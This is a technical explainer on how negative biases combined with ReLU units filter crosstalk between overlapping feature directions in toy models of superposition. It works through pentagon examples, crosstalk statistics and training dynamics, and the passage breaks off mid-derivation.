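# Negative biases and ReLU thresholds as filters against crosstalk between superposed features

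## Overlapping features and the crosstalk they cause

A layer of a neural network represents what it has computed about an input as a list of d numbers, called the activation vector. Many networks appear to represent far more than d properties of the input in this vector. This causes crosstalk, in which the presence of one property produces faint traces of others that are absent. A negative bias followed by a ReLU is a simple filter against these traces. The bias is a learned constant that the network adds to a number, and the ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Together they set small values to zero, and crosstalk consists mostly of small values. However, a property that is only weakly present also produces a small value, so the filter removes it too.

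### Features, directions and readings

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents by a direction in its activation space, the d-dimensional space that contains the activation vector. "Is written in French" could be a feature of a text, and "contains a floppy ear" a feature of a photograph. The vocabulary comes largely from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a report from the AI company Anthropic. They considered three definitions of "feature": any function of the input, any property that people can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They had the third in mind as they wrote but were not strongly committed to it. The choice of definition makes little difference to the arithmetic of crosstalk.

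What does matter is how the features combine. Each of the n features has a direction wᵢ, a vector of d numbers, and an activation xᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent and larger the more strongly it is present. The network stores them all by adding up the directions, each multiplied by its activation:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

The linear representation hypothesis is that real networks work roughly like this. The best-known evidence for it is the arithmetic of word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The hypothesis is not the whole truth, though. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists studies of language models in which a quantity varies along a curve, or a concept spans several dimensions.

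A later part of the network can measure how active feature i is by projecting h onto wᵢ, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The result, wᵢ·h, is the feature's reading. If all feature directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, each reading equals the feature's activation.

### Why more than d directions must overlap

A d-dimensional space holds at most d mutually perpendicular vectors, because such vectors are linearly independent (none is a combination of the rest). With n features and n greater than d, at least one pair must therefore have a nonzero dot product wᵢ·wⱼ, which is the overlap of the two features.

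The total overlap between features also has a lower bound. If the columns of a matrix W are the n feature directions, each of length one, then the n × n matrix WᵀW lists the overlap of every pair, with ones on the diagonal. Its eigenvalues sum to n, and at most d of them are nonzero because the directions lie in d dimensions. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest, at n²/d, when d eigenvalues equal n/d. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal shows that the squared overlaps between different features add up to at least n(n − d)/d. Averaged over all pairs, the squared overlap is at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), which is close to 1/d when features far outnumber dimensions. In that case, no arrangement of the directions can bring the root-mean-square overlap much below 1/√d.

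Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, so that the features overlap. Shi and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires that some decoder can recover each feature to a stated accuracy. They warn against the common mistake of inferring superposition solely from a neuron that responds to several unrelated features. Perpendicular feature directions rotated away from the neuron axes also produce such neurons, even though the features do not overlap.

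Recovery is possible because the features are sparse, meaning that only a few of the n features are active on any one input. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. If k is the average number of active features, a given feature is active with probability p = k/n. In the survey's smallest case, two on/off features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so the network stores only h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, unless both features are active, in which case they cancel and both outputs are zero. For independent features this happens with probability p², which becomes negligible next to p as the features get rarer. Without the ReLU, the best linear readout explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

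### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether a network would arrive at superposition by training alone, and built about the smallest network in which it could. The input x is a list of n numbers standing for feature activations. Each is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, a choice they call arbitrary. The network squeezes the list into d numbers, h = Wx, and tries to rebuild it with the same weights turned around:

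x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here b is a list of n biases, one for each output. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error between x′ and x, with each feature's error multiplied by an importance weight. Using Wᵀ to map back to the features makes clear which direction belongs to which feature, and Wᵀ would be the exact inverse if the directions were perpendicular. The network includes a bias so that it can output the average value of a feature it has not stored and, when the bias is negative, discard small amounts of noise.

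The baseline was the same network trained without the ReLU. With 20 features and 5 dimensions, it kept the five most important features at right angles and dropped the other fifteen at every level of sparsity. The ReLU network did the same on dense inputs. On sparser inputs it stored extra features, first in opposite pairs like the one above and then, as sparsity increased further, in more crowded arrangements.

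With five features in two dimensions and 90% of the inputs zero, the feature directions form a pentagon. Suppose a single feature is active at strength one and all directions have length one. The two features on the far side of the pentagon, at 144 degrees, get readings of −0.81, which the ReLU turns into zero. The two neighbours, at 72 degrees, get readings of +0.31, which the ReLU removes only if a bias of −0.31 or lower is added first. The trained pentagon networks do have slightly negative biases, though this example doesn't explain how training arrives at them.

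For any arrangement, the reading behind output i splits into two parts:

wᵢ·h = g xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ, with the sum over all j other than i

The gain g = wᵢ·wᵢ is the factor that multiplies the feature's own activation in its reading. In the toy model, it equals the squared length of the feature's direction. The sum is the crosstalk, the part of the reading that other active features cause. In a real network, the reading also has a third part, which comes from whatever in h does not belong to any feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) divides the crosstalk by the gain to put it on the same scale as the activations, so the reading becomes g(xᵢ + ηᵢ). Below, σ is the standard deviation of ηᵢ, the typical size of the crosstalk before the gain is applied.

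The term "crosstalk" was used for associative memories, networks that recall a stored pattern from a damaged copy, before it was applied to superposed features. In these networks, it means the disturbance that the other stored patterns add to each unit's input, as Dehghani (2026) explains in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*. In *Self-control Dynamics for Sparsely Coded Networks with Synaptic Noise*, Bollé and Heylen counter crosstalk with a threshold that they compute from its size.

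### How large the crosstalk is

Layers with hundreds or thousands of dimensions have far more room than the pentagon's plane, so even randomly chosen directions overlap little. If we rotate the axes so that one of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis, their overlap is the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that vector's d coordinates sum to one, and by symmetry each averages 1/d, so the overlap is typically about 1/√d in size and is equally likely to be positive or negative. When n is much larger than d, this is close to the minimum that the counting argument allows.

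Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) proved in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* that, as the dimension d grows, the angles between random directions approach a normal distribution around 90 degrees, with a spread of about 1/√d radians. For d = 1,000, that is less than two degrees. Their results for the extreme angles show that, among very many pairs, a few overlap much more than is typical. With 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the closest pair overlaps by roughly 0.17, more than five times the typical 0.03.

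Now let k features be active at strength one. The reading of an absent feature collects k overlaps, each with variance 1/d. Their signs are random, so they partly cancel, and it is the variances that add. The total variance is k/d and the typical size of the crosstalk is

σ ≈ √(k/d)

With d = 1,000 and k = 10, this gives 0.1, a tenth of the signal from a feature that is fully on. Crosstalk grows with the square root of the number of active features, so four times as many active features only double it. The total number of features, n, does not appear in the formula, but it matters later because more features create more chances for errors.

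Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, derived the exact distribution of readings for on/off features whose directions have independent, normally distributed entries. Readings of absent features centre on 0 with variance k/d. Readings of active features centre on 1 with variance (k + 1)/d, which is slightly larger because the lengths of random directions also vary. In the example the standard deviations are 0.100 and 0.105, so the rough estimate is close to the exact result.

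When activations vary in strength, weak ones contribute less crosstalk. Guo and colleagues write the variance of the crosstalk as the product of the number of active features, their mean squared activation and the mean squared overlap. Activations uniform between 0 and 1, as in the original toy model, have a mean square of one third, which reduces the crosstalk in the example from 0.1 to about 0.06. Guo and colleagues assume that the crosstalk is normally distributed and that the overlaps are at their theoretical minimum, though neither is exactly true of a trained network. Their calculated loss still follows that of trained toy models with 10,000 features and 50 active on average, but is slightly too high once the network has room to store every feature.

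The estimate describes typical crosstalk, but the actual crosstalk can be larger. In the worst case, the overlaps of all the active features push in the same direction, and the crosstalk can reach k times the largest overlap in the network. For the 10,000 random directions described above, this ceiling is about 1.7, well above the signal of a fully active feature. Hardly any input comes near it if features switch on independently. But if features that tend to occur together also overlap positively, the cancellation that produces the square root in the estimate may not happen.

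Some evidence suggests that features also overlap in language models, which have to represent more than fifty thousand tokens (words and pieces of words) in at most a few thousand dimensions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, examined four families of open models and found strong superposition, in quantitative agreement with a toy model in which squared overlaps shrink in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions.

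### Two ways to be wrong

Crosstalk of 0.1 usually does little harm in a single reading, but the network takes a reading for every feature, and the errors add up. Suppose a network with no bias stores 10,000 features as random directions of length one in 1,000 dimensions, and ten of them are active at strength one. The ReLU zeroes the absent features whose readings are negative, which is about half of them. The other 5,000 or so are false positives, meaning nonzero outputs for absent features. They average 0.08, and their squared errors add up to about 50. A network that output zero for everything would miss all ten active features and have a squared error of only 10, so in this example superposition with a ReLU and no bias produces five times the error of storing nothing.

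A negative bias can remove most of the false readings because nearly all of them are small. Only about 13 of the 9,990 absent features have a reading above 0.3, and on most inputs none reaches 0.5. The bias b sets a cutoff θ = −b/g, the activation strength below which a feature's output is zero when there is no crosstalk. If every active feature had strength one, a cutoff between 0.3 and 0.5 would remove nearly all the false positives without deleting any of the ten active features.

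However, activations in the toy model do not all have strength one. When they are uniform between 0 and 1, a cutoff of 0.3 deletes close to a third of the genuine ones. The bias also weakens those that survive, because it lowers large and small readings by the same amount. Signal is lost whenever the network sets a genuine activation to zero or outputs it at too low a value. A higher cutoff removes more false positives but loses more signal. The problem is to find a cutoff that removes most of the false positives without losing too much of the signal. That cutoff depends on how many features are active, how many dimensions they share and how strong their activations usually are.

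## What a negative bias and a ReLU do to one reading

Take a single output of the toy model and the feature it belongs to, with activation x, gain g and crosstalk η (measured before the gain, as above). The network adds the bias to the reading and applies the ReLU:

output = ReLU(g·x + g·η + b)

The gain multiplies both the activation and the crosstalk, so we can take it outside. The sum in the brackets equals g(x + η + b/g), and b/g is −θ by the definition of the cutoff. Because g is positive, and the ReLU of a positive multiple of a number is the same multiple of its ReLU,

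output = g · ReLU(x + η − θ)

A negative bias makes θ positive. The output is zero when x + η is at or below θ. Otherwise, the network subtracts θ from x + η and multiplies the result by g.

Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, use an equation of this form to solve the toy model for very large numbers of features. The algebra is the same, but they let the encoding and decoding weights differ, so their gain is a diagonal entry of the product of the two weight matrices and need not be a squared length. One of their trained networks has 512 features, gains of about 1.29 and biases of about −0.18, which puts the cutoff at 0.14. Without crosstalk, a feature at strength 0.1 produces no output in this network, one at 0.3 comes out as 0.21, and one at 1 as 1.11. Output equals input at a strength of 0.62, below which features come out too small and above which they come out too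 large.

A single output receives only the sum of signal and crosstalk, x + η, and can't separate the two. In the same network, a feature at strength 0.2 without crosstalk and an absent feature with crosstalk of 0.2 both produce an output of 0.08. Crosstalk therefore acts like noise, as Cowsik and colleagues point out, even though the activations of the other features determine it completely. It can lift an absent feature above the cutoff or push a present one below it.

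The bias and ReLU change the reading but not the stored activation vector h, so a feature can still be present in h when its output is zero. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) examines 100 networks that hold two features in opposite directions. In these networks, the ReLU can cut off a usable reading of one feature, and shifting the bias can expose it again. Whatever uses this output therefore loses what the cutoff removes, but another part of the network with a different bias could still read it.

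### A one-sided soft threshold

In signal processing, soft thresholding sets every value within β of zero to zero and moves all other values towards zero by β. Feature activations in the toy model are never negative, so the network needs only the upper half of this rule, which gives zero for values up to β and z − β for any larger value z. *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2016) shows that this is the same function as ReLU(z − β). A ReLU with a negative bias is therefore a one-sided soft threshold, and its threshold is −b on the scale of the readings and θ on the scale of the activations.

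The same work derives the rule from a small optimisation problem. Suppose we want an output y that is close to a reading r, but each unit of output carries a charge of β. We then minimise

½(y − r)² + βy, with y ≥ 0

Setting the derivative to zero gives y = r − β. If r − β is negative, the best allowed choice is y = 0. The penalty per unit of y is constant, so every feature with a positive output is reduced by the same amount, β, whether it is strong or weak. The toy model is trained on squared error alone, without this penalty, so the match in the function's form doesn't by itself explain why training would choose a negative bias.

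A soft threshold has no jump at the cutoff, so a value just above it produces an output just above zero. Crosstalk that barely exceeds the cutoff therefore adds little error. But a soft threshold also subtracts a constant from every value above the cutoff. Hard thresholding, the basis of some later fixes, avoids this by leaving those values unchanged.

The gain can make up for the subtraction, but only at one strength. Without crosstalk, the output g(x − θ) is a straight line above the cutoff, and for g greater than 1 it meets the correct value x at a single point. That is enough if every active feature has the same strength. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 50 on/off features in 25 dimensions, arranged so that every overlap is either 1/7 or −1/7. In its example input, six features are active, and only their readings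 exceed 6/7. A bias of −6/7 therefore silences the 44 absent features and leaves small positive remainders for the six active ones. Multiplying by 7/3 brings these back close to 1. A network can do this multiplication without a separate step by lengthening every direction by a factor of √(7/3) and multiplying the bias by 7/3. Signal and crosstalk then grow by the same factor, and the cutoff stays at 6/7.

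### Why the ReLU needs a bias

If only one feature is active, every negative reading belongs to an absent feature, so the ReLU gives exactly the correct value by setting it to zero. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe negative interference as free in this case. A negative bias lets the ReLU remove small positive crosstalk too, by shifting it below zero first. Without the ReLU, the bias would lower all outputs by the same amount and leave the differences between them unchanged.

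Using the ReLU without a bias also has a side effect. Crosstalk with an average of zero no longer averages zero afterwards, because the ReLU deletes the negative values that balanced the positive ones. Zhou (2026), in *Structural Instability of Feature Composition*, a study of what happens when several feature directions are added to a model's activations at once, gives the size of the shift. For normally distributed crosstalk with standard deviation σ, and a gain of 1, an absent feature has an average output of

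σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

In the earlier example of 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions with ten active features, σ is 0.1 and the ReLU's average output for an absent feature is 0.04. A later neuron that adds up all the outputs with equal weights would receive about 400 from the absent features and about 10 from the active ones. Without the ReLU, positive and negative crosstalk would mostly cancel in this sum, leaving an error of around 10 in either direction. Zhou calls the ReLU's effect a ratchet because it turns positive and negative fluctuations into an upward drift.

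The ReLU doesn't make large false readings more common, as Zhou also notes, because the chance that crosstalk exceeds a given positive level is the same before and after it. The drift comes from the many small positive readings, which a cutoff removes. At θ = 0.3, three standard deviations, the average output of an absent feature falls by a factor of about a thousand, and the absent features' total contribution falls from 400 to about 0.4.

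### The two jobs of the bias

So far the crosstalk has had an average of zero. If its average is some other number m, the bias has to do two different things, which we can separate by rewriting the formula:

output = g · ReLU(x + (η − m) − (θ − m))

Part of the bias, −gm, subtracts the average crosstalk. The rest, −g(θ − m), sets a margin that fluctuations around the average must exceed to produce an output.

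A negative bias weakens the signal only through its margin, the part beyond what is needed to cancel the average interference. Suppose the feature directions all lean slightly the same way, so their overlaps average +0.05, and ten features are active at strength 1. Absent features then read 0.5 on average, and the readings of active features are too high by almost as much. A bias of −0.5 corrects both errors. Lowering the bias further suppresses more of the fluctuations but also pushes the readings of active features below their true values.

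Both parts are visible in the bias that Ivanitskiy and colleagues choose for features that are either off or on at strength 1, each with probability p:

bᵢ = −½g − p Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ), with the sum over all j other than i

The sum, multiplied by p, is the average crosstalk in the reading. The term −½g sets the threshold halfway between 0 and g, the readings that an absent and an active feature would give without crosstalk. If the directions have length one and add up to zero, each feature's overlaps with the others sum to −1. The average crosstalk is then slightly negative, and the bias becomes −½ + k/n. With k = 10 active features out of n = 10,000, the k/n correction is 0.001.

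Average crosstalk is similarly small in trained toy models. Guo and colleagues observe that it cannot affect the achievable error, because changing the bias cancels it. They also find that the average overlap in their trained networks typically reaches its lowest possible value, −1/(n − 1) for n features. A lower value would make the squared length of the sum of all the directions negative. In their setting of 10,000 features with 50 active on average, at a mean strength of 1, the average crosstalk is then about −0.005. By their formula, crosstalk fluctuates around that average with a standard deviation of roughly 0.24 if the network has 1,000 dimensions. Nearly all of the bias in such a network therefore goes into the margin.

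### The pentagon in numbers

The pentagon has only five unit-length directions, so every reading can be followed. In the steps below, the features are numbered in order around the pentagon, and only feature 1 is active, at strength 1.

| Step | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1.000 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| After adding a bias of −0.309 | 0.691 | 0 | −1.118 | −1.118 | 0 |
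| After the ReLU | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After multiplying by 1.447 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bias that silences features 2 and 5 also subtracts 0.309 from feature 1. Multiplying by 1.447, which is 1/0.691, restores the lost amount. The network does this multiplication before adding the bias, using directions of length 1.203 to give a gain of 1.447. A bias of −0.447 then keeps the cutoff at 0.309.

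If feature 1 is active at strength 0.5, the crosstalk it causes in its neighbours' readings also halves, to 0.155 before the gain, so a cutoff of 0.155 would remove it. But the bias is constant and still subtracts 0.309. The output for feature 1 is therefore 1.447 × (0.5 − 0.309) = 0.276, little more than half the true value. If its strength is below 0.309, feature 1 produces no output, even though the crosstalk is then less than 0.1.

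Whether the filter is worth having depends on how often features are weak. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, derived an exact formula for the toy model's error when exactly one feature is active, with a strength distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. They also calculated the best length and bias for the pentagon. The last column below shows the average squared errors from their formula, summed over the five outputs.

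| Gain | Bias | Cutoff | Output for a feature at 1 | Output for a feature at 0.5 | Output for each absent neighbour of a feature at 1 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.309 | 0.064 |
| 1 | −0.309 | 0.309 | 0.691 | 0.191 | 0 | 0.076 |
| 1 | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.184 | 0.028 |
| 1.447 | −0.447 | 0.309 | 1.000 | 0.276 | 0 | 0.032 |
| 1.370 | −0.282 | 0.206 | 1.088 | 0.403 | 0.141 | 0.016 |

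With a gain of 1, a bias just strong enough to remove all the crosstalk is worse than no bias, because it subtracts more from the genuine feature than from its neighbours. A weaker bias of −0.125 cuts the error by more than half. Raising the gain as well allows a stronger bias, and the best combination, in the last row, has a quarter of the error of the ReLU alone. Its cutoff is still well below 0.309, so strong features leak into their neighbours, but this leakage adds less error than deleting more of the weak features would. That balance shifts with the number of features and dimensions.

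### Two active features

These figures assume that only one feature is active at a time. Suppose features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1. Their directions overlap by −0.809, so each lowers the other's reading to 0.191. Feature 2 is inactive, but it lies between them and picks up 0.309 from each, so its reading is 0.618. Features 4 and 5 each have a reading of −0.5.

With a gain of 1.447 and a cutoff of 0.309, both active features disappear, and the only output is 0.447 for feature 2. The best values for single features fail in the same way, since their cutoff of 0.206 still deletes features 1 and 3, and feature 2 comes out as 0.564. Any cutoff low enough to keep features 1 and 3 also lets through the false reading for feature 2, which is more than three times as large as theirs.

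A better filter wouldn't solve this, because the stored vector is already missing the information. Adding the directions of features 1 and 3 gives 0.618 times the direction of feature 2, so the network stores the same vector for this input as for one in which only feature 2 is active, at strength 0.618. No function of that vector can return the right answer for both inputs. By contrast, a higher bias could recover a weak feature that fell below the cutoff.

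Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the same ambiguity with colours. They store amounts of red, green and blue along three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Equal amounts of all three cancel, so dark red (one third red, no green or blue) has the same stored vector as salmon (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue). If at most two of the three colours can be present, only the dark red is possible. In the pentagon, the ambiguity goes away only if at most one feature can be active.

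Neighbouring pairs behave differently. If two neighbours such as features 1 and 2 are active at strength 1, each raises the other's reading to 1.309. Only these two readings exceed the cutoff of 0.309, but with a gain of 1.447 both features come out as 1.447 instead of 1. Of the ten possible pairs, the network overstates the strengths of the five that are neighbours, and for the other five it produces a single false feature and loses both real ones.

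The filter works in the pentagon only because such pairs are rare when features are sparse. If each feature is independently active on 10% of inputs, about 20% of the inputs with any active feature have two or more. If each is active on 1% of inputs, the share falls to about 2%.

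## How training arrives at a negative bias

Training sets the toy model's biases and feature directions together, and the biases of stored features turn negative only when the inputs are sparse enough. Elhage and colleagues saw this in their networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions, where each feature had 0.7 times the importance weight of the previous one.

### Biases as the inputs become sparser

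On dense inputs, the five stored features have directions at right angles and biases of zero. Each of the fifteen dropped features has a positive bias equal to its average value, which is the constant output with the smallest average squared error. A feature that is always active, with a strength uniform between 0 and 1, has an average value of 0.5. A constant output of 0.5 gives an average squared error of 1/12, compared with 1/3 for an output of zero.

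As inputs become sparser, the less important features are the first to form opposite pairs. On the sparsest inputs, all twenty features share dimensions, and positive overlaps and negative biases appear together. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions showed the same pattern.

The loss explains this order. Elhage and colleagues split it by the number of active features:

L = (1 − p)ⁿ L₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + …

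L₀ is the error on an empty input, L₁ is the error on inputs with one active feature, summed over the features, and the remaining terms cover inputs with two or more active features. With 20 features, each active on 1% of inputs, 82% of inputs are empty, 17% have one active feature and fewer than 2% have more.

On an empty input every reading is zero, so output i equals ReLU(bᵢ). Positive biases therefore add error here and negative ones don't. When feature j alone is active at strength x, any other output i equals

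ReLU((wᵢ·wⱼ)x + bᵢ)

An inactive feature's output is zero unless the crosstalk exceeds −bᵢ. Opposite pairs cause only negative crosstalk, so a negative bias would only weaken the active feature. But a d-dimensional space fits at most 2d directions with no positive overlap between any two of them. In five dimensions, that allows ten features in five opposite pairs. An eleventh must overlap positively with at least one other, which creates positive crosstalk that a negative bias can remove.

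In two dimensions the limit is four features, arranged as a square. Chen and colleagues calculated the direction length and bias at which the gradient of the loss is zero for regular polygons, with one feature active at a time:

| Features in two dimensions | Overlap of neighbours, before the gain | Gain | Bias | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.309 | 1.370 | −0.282 | 0.206 |
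| 6 | 0.500 | 1.744 | −0.618 | 0.354 |
| 7 | 0.623 | 2.098 | −0.967 | 0.461 |

The cutoff rises as neighbours move closer together, but from the pentagon on it stays below their overlap.

### The pull on a single bias

Gradient descent reaches these values by small steps. Take one output, y = ReLU(r + b), where r is the reading, and its squared error (y − x)². If r + b is positive, a small increase in b raises y by the same amount, so the derivative of the error is 2(y − x). If r + b is negative, the output stays at zero and the derivative is zero. Averaged over inputs, the gradient is

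∂L/∂b = 2 · E[(y − x) · 1(y > 0)]

where 1(y > 0) equals one when the output is positive and zero otherwise. An importance weight would multiply the whole expression. Training moves b in the opposite direction to the gradient. A false positive, with x = 0 and y > 0, therefore pushes the bias down in proportion to its size. A genuine activation pushes it up if the output is positive but too small, and down if the output is too large.

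An output of zero contributes nothing to the bias's gradient, even if the filter has deleted a genuine activation. The zero gradient is correct, because lowering the bias increases the error on a weak activation only until its output reaches zero. Lowering the bias further doesn't change the error.

The bias stops changing when the false positives balance the net shortfall in the surviving genuine activations. For the pentagon in the table, both average 0.0094 per output and input.

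Guo and colleagues began with random directions of length one and all biases at zero. With 10,000 features, 50 of them active on average, strengths uniform between 0 and 2, and 1,000 dimensions, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of about 0.26, and an absent feature's output averages about 0.10. Each feature is absent from 99.5% of inputs, and when it is present, the crosstalk raises its reading about as often as it lowers it. Almost all of the gradient on the biases therefore pushes them down at the start of training. The opposing push begins only after the biases have fallen, when genuine activations come out too small.

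The upward push is weaker for rare features because they are seldom active. Guo and colleagues also trained networks with some features more frequent than others, and the frequent ones ended up with less negative biases. They attribute this to frequent features having less crosstalk to filter out, because training gives them more room.

### Dropped features and silent outputs

When a network has too few dimensions to store every feature, Guo and colleagues find that the direction lengths and biases fall into two tight groups, one for stored features and one for dropped ones. The dropped features typically have negative biases too, although a small positive bias would be better. If such a feature has a constant output b ≥ 0, its average squared error is

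b² − 2pb·v̄ + p·E[v²]

where v is the strength of the feature when active and v̄ is its mean. The minimum is at b = p·v̄, the feature's average value, and a negative bias costs p²v̄² more than that.

Guo and colleagues attribute the negative values to the vanishing gradient. When a feature's direction has almost zero length and its bias is negative, the output is zero on every input, so the bias gets no gradient and doesn't change. The biases probably became negative early in training, when every feature still had a direction of length one and false positives were pushing all the biases down. The optimiser also didn't use weight decay, which shrinks parameters towards zero and could have brought these biases back up.

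This adds very little error when features are rare. In the example above, the best bias for a dropped feature is 0.005, and missing it adds 0.000025 to an error of about 0.0067. The effect is larger in small networks. In the setting of Chen and colleagues, with six features in two dimensions and one active at a time, a pentagon that drops the sixth feature has an error of 0.0687 if the sixth bias is negative and 0.0618 if it is 1/12. The difference is exactly p²v̄², or 1/144.

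The same mechanism can stop a useful output from ever firing again. Chen and colleagues trained networks of this size on 1,000 samples, starting near a square arrangement. The error stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly. One drop, from 0.104 to 0.069, came when a square became a pentagon, but they never saw the pentagon become a hexagon, which has an error of only 0.048. A sixth output that never fires may be part of the reason. As long as the sixth direction is short enough and its bias is negative, changing either has no effect on the error, so gradient descent doesn't adjust them.

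The other drops fit this explanation. In all but one, the number of dropped features with a positive bias fell by one. An output with a positive bias and no direction fires on every input, so its error can still train it. The exception was a pentagon whose silent sixth output acquired a positive bias, so a silent output does not always stay silent. In the toy model, a feature's direction also affects the readings of the other outputs, so their errors can move the direction, which may lift the feature's own reading above the cutoff again.

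A neuron with separate incoming and outgoing weights can't recover this way, because neither set receives a gradient while the neuron is inactive. This is a familiar problem in sparse autoencoders, which are wide, sparsely active networks that researchers train to split a model's activations into features. *From Insight to Intervention* (2026) applies them to recommender systems and counts a neuron as dead if it hasn't fired for a set number of inputs, such as 10 million tokens. Its autoencoders rank activations and keep only the strongest, but a neuron that never ranks high enough still stops learning.

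### Changing the bias on purpose

Chen and colleagues' formula shows how much the bias contributes to the pentagon. With zero bias and the best direction length, the error for five features is 0.053, compared with the 0.016 given earlier for the best gain and bias. A square that drops the fifth feature, with no positive bias to compensate, has an error of 0.067. Storing the fifth feature therefore reduces the error by about 20% without a bias and about 75% with one.

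Comparable experiments on larger networks are less conclusive. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 1,024 features in fixed random directions, adjusting only the biases and a matrix between encoding and decoding. The error fell roughly in inverse proportion to training time, and they report that this rate appears only with the ReLU and the bias. But their linear analysis leaves out both, so it doesn't separate their effects.

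In one variant, Guo and colleagues froze even more of the model, fixing all 10,000 directions at random and training only two numbers, a length and a bias shared by every feature. The error still varied with the number of dimensions much as it did in the full model, so the filter does not depend on a careful arrangement of directions, although training them does improve it. Only large positive crosstalk gets past a negative bias, and Guo and colleagues found that such values were rarer in networks with trained directions than a normal distribution with the same variance would predict.

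Another approach is to change the bias's initial value. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compressed 512 features into 64 dimensions with a fixed random matrix and trained a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons, followed by a linear layer, to recover them. About eight features were active at a time. When the biases started near zero, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same error with very different solutions. Higher rates produced more neurons that responded to a single feature. These neurons had negative biases, while those that responded to many features had positive biases. With this many neurons, a low error doesn't require most biases to be negative.

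Jermyn and colleagues next started the biases at around −1, much larger in magnitude than the typical initial reading of about 0.125. No neuron fired, so the gradient vanished and training stalled. To fix this, they applied weight decay to the biases alone, which slowly raised them until neurons began to fire. They switched it off for the second half of training. The networks then developed many single-feature neurons at every learning rate tested, with an error close to that of the earlier networks. The starting value mattered little as long as it was below about −√p. When it was closer to zero, the number of single-feature neurons dropped quickly.

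The speed of the decay mattered more. On very sparse inputs, each feature appears rarely and the network learns slowly, so the negative biases had mostly decayed before it learned many features. Computing absolute values, a harder task, also needed slower decay or a higher learning rate. At the highest learning rate, some neurons ended with large negative biases and almost never fired.

In two of the trained networks, Jermyn and colleagues measured how strong a feature had to be before its single-feature neurons responded. The threshold was about 0.4 when each feature was active on 1 in 64 inputs, and about 0.3 when each was active on 1 in 256. Sparsity makes it worthwhile to crowd features together, which requires negative biases. But for a given number of features and dimensions, greater sparsity also reduces the crosstalk that the biases have to remove.

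A training procedure can set a neuron's bias according to how often the neuron fires, instead of learning the bias by gradient descent. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) does this for sparse autoencoders. Its method, Group Bias Adaptation, divides the neurons into groups and gives each group a target firing frequency. It stores each neuron's recent pre-activation values and periodically adjusts the bias to bring the neuron closer to its target. If a neuron fires too often, the method lowers its bias by a fraction of its strongest recent activation. Subtracting the full amount would silence the neuron on all the stored inputs. Because the rule uses stored values and not the gradient, it can also adjust the bias of a neuron that has stopped firing. Jermyn and colleagues had tried adjusting biases by firing rate in their toy networks, but this worked no better than their simpler weight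 decay.

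## Where the best cutoff lies when activations vary in strength

In the pentagon, the best bias follows from a few angles, but ten thousand features have about 50 million pairwise overlaps, too many to treat one by one. Liu and colleagues wrote down the toy model's error for inputs with a single active feature but could not find the weights and biases that minimise it. They could tell only that the biases should be small, negative and of the same order of magnitude as the overlaps.

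Cowsik et al. and Guo et al. got further by not tracking individual overlaps. In a large network, the crosstalk in one reading is a sum of many small terms, so it roughly follows a normal distribution. Once the bias has cancelled the average crosstalk, only the standard deviation σ matters. The gain and the bias are then the two numbers left to choose.

### The error on absent and present features

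The normal approximation works only if no small group of overlaps dominates the sum. Cowsik and colleagues tested this in trained networks. For each output, they divided the sum of the overlaps' cubed absolute values by the 3/2 power of the sum of their squares. This ratio is 1 if a single overlap causes all the crosstalk, and 0.01 if ten thousand equal overlaps share it. Even the highest ratio in each network fell towards zero as the number of features grew. Among the smaller networks, it was low only in those trained on less sparse inputs.

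A feature is absent with probability 1 − p and present with probability p, so its average squared error is

L = (1 − p) · L_absent + p · L_present

L_absent is the average of g²·ReLU(η − θ)², the squared size of a false positive. L_present is the average of (g·ReLU(v + η − θ) − v)², where v is the feature's strength when it is active. A lower bias reduces L_absent but, beyond a certain point, increases L_present. Sparsity gives L_absent much more weight, since a feature with p = 0.005 is absent 199 times as often as it is present.

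Following Guo and colleagues, we write the bias as

b = −βσ

From here on, β is the size of the bias, measured in standard deviations of crosstalk. The soft threshold above used the same letter for an arbitrary threshold. If σ is small, the bias is small too and the best gain is close to 1, so the cutoff is close to βσ. The formulas below keep only the leading terms in σ.

For an absent feature, averaging over the normal distribution gives

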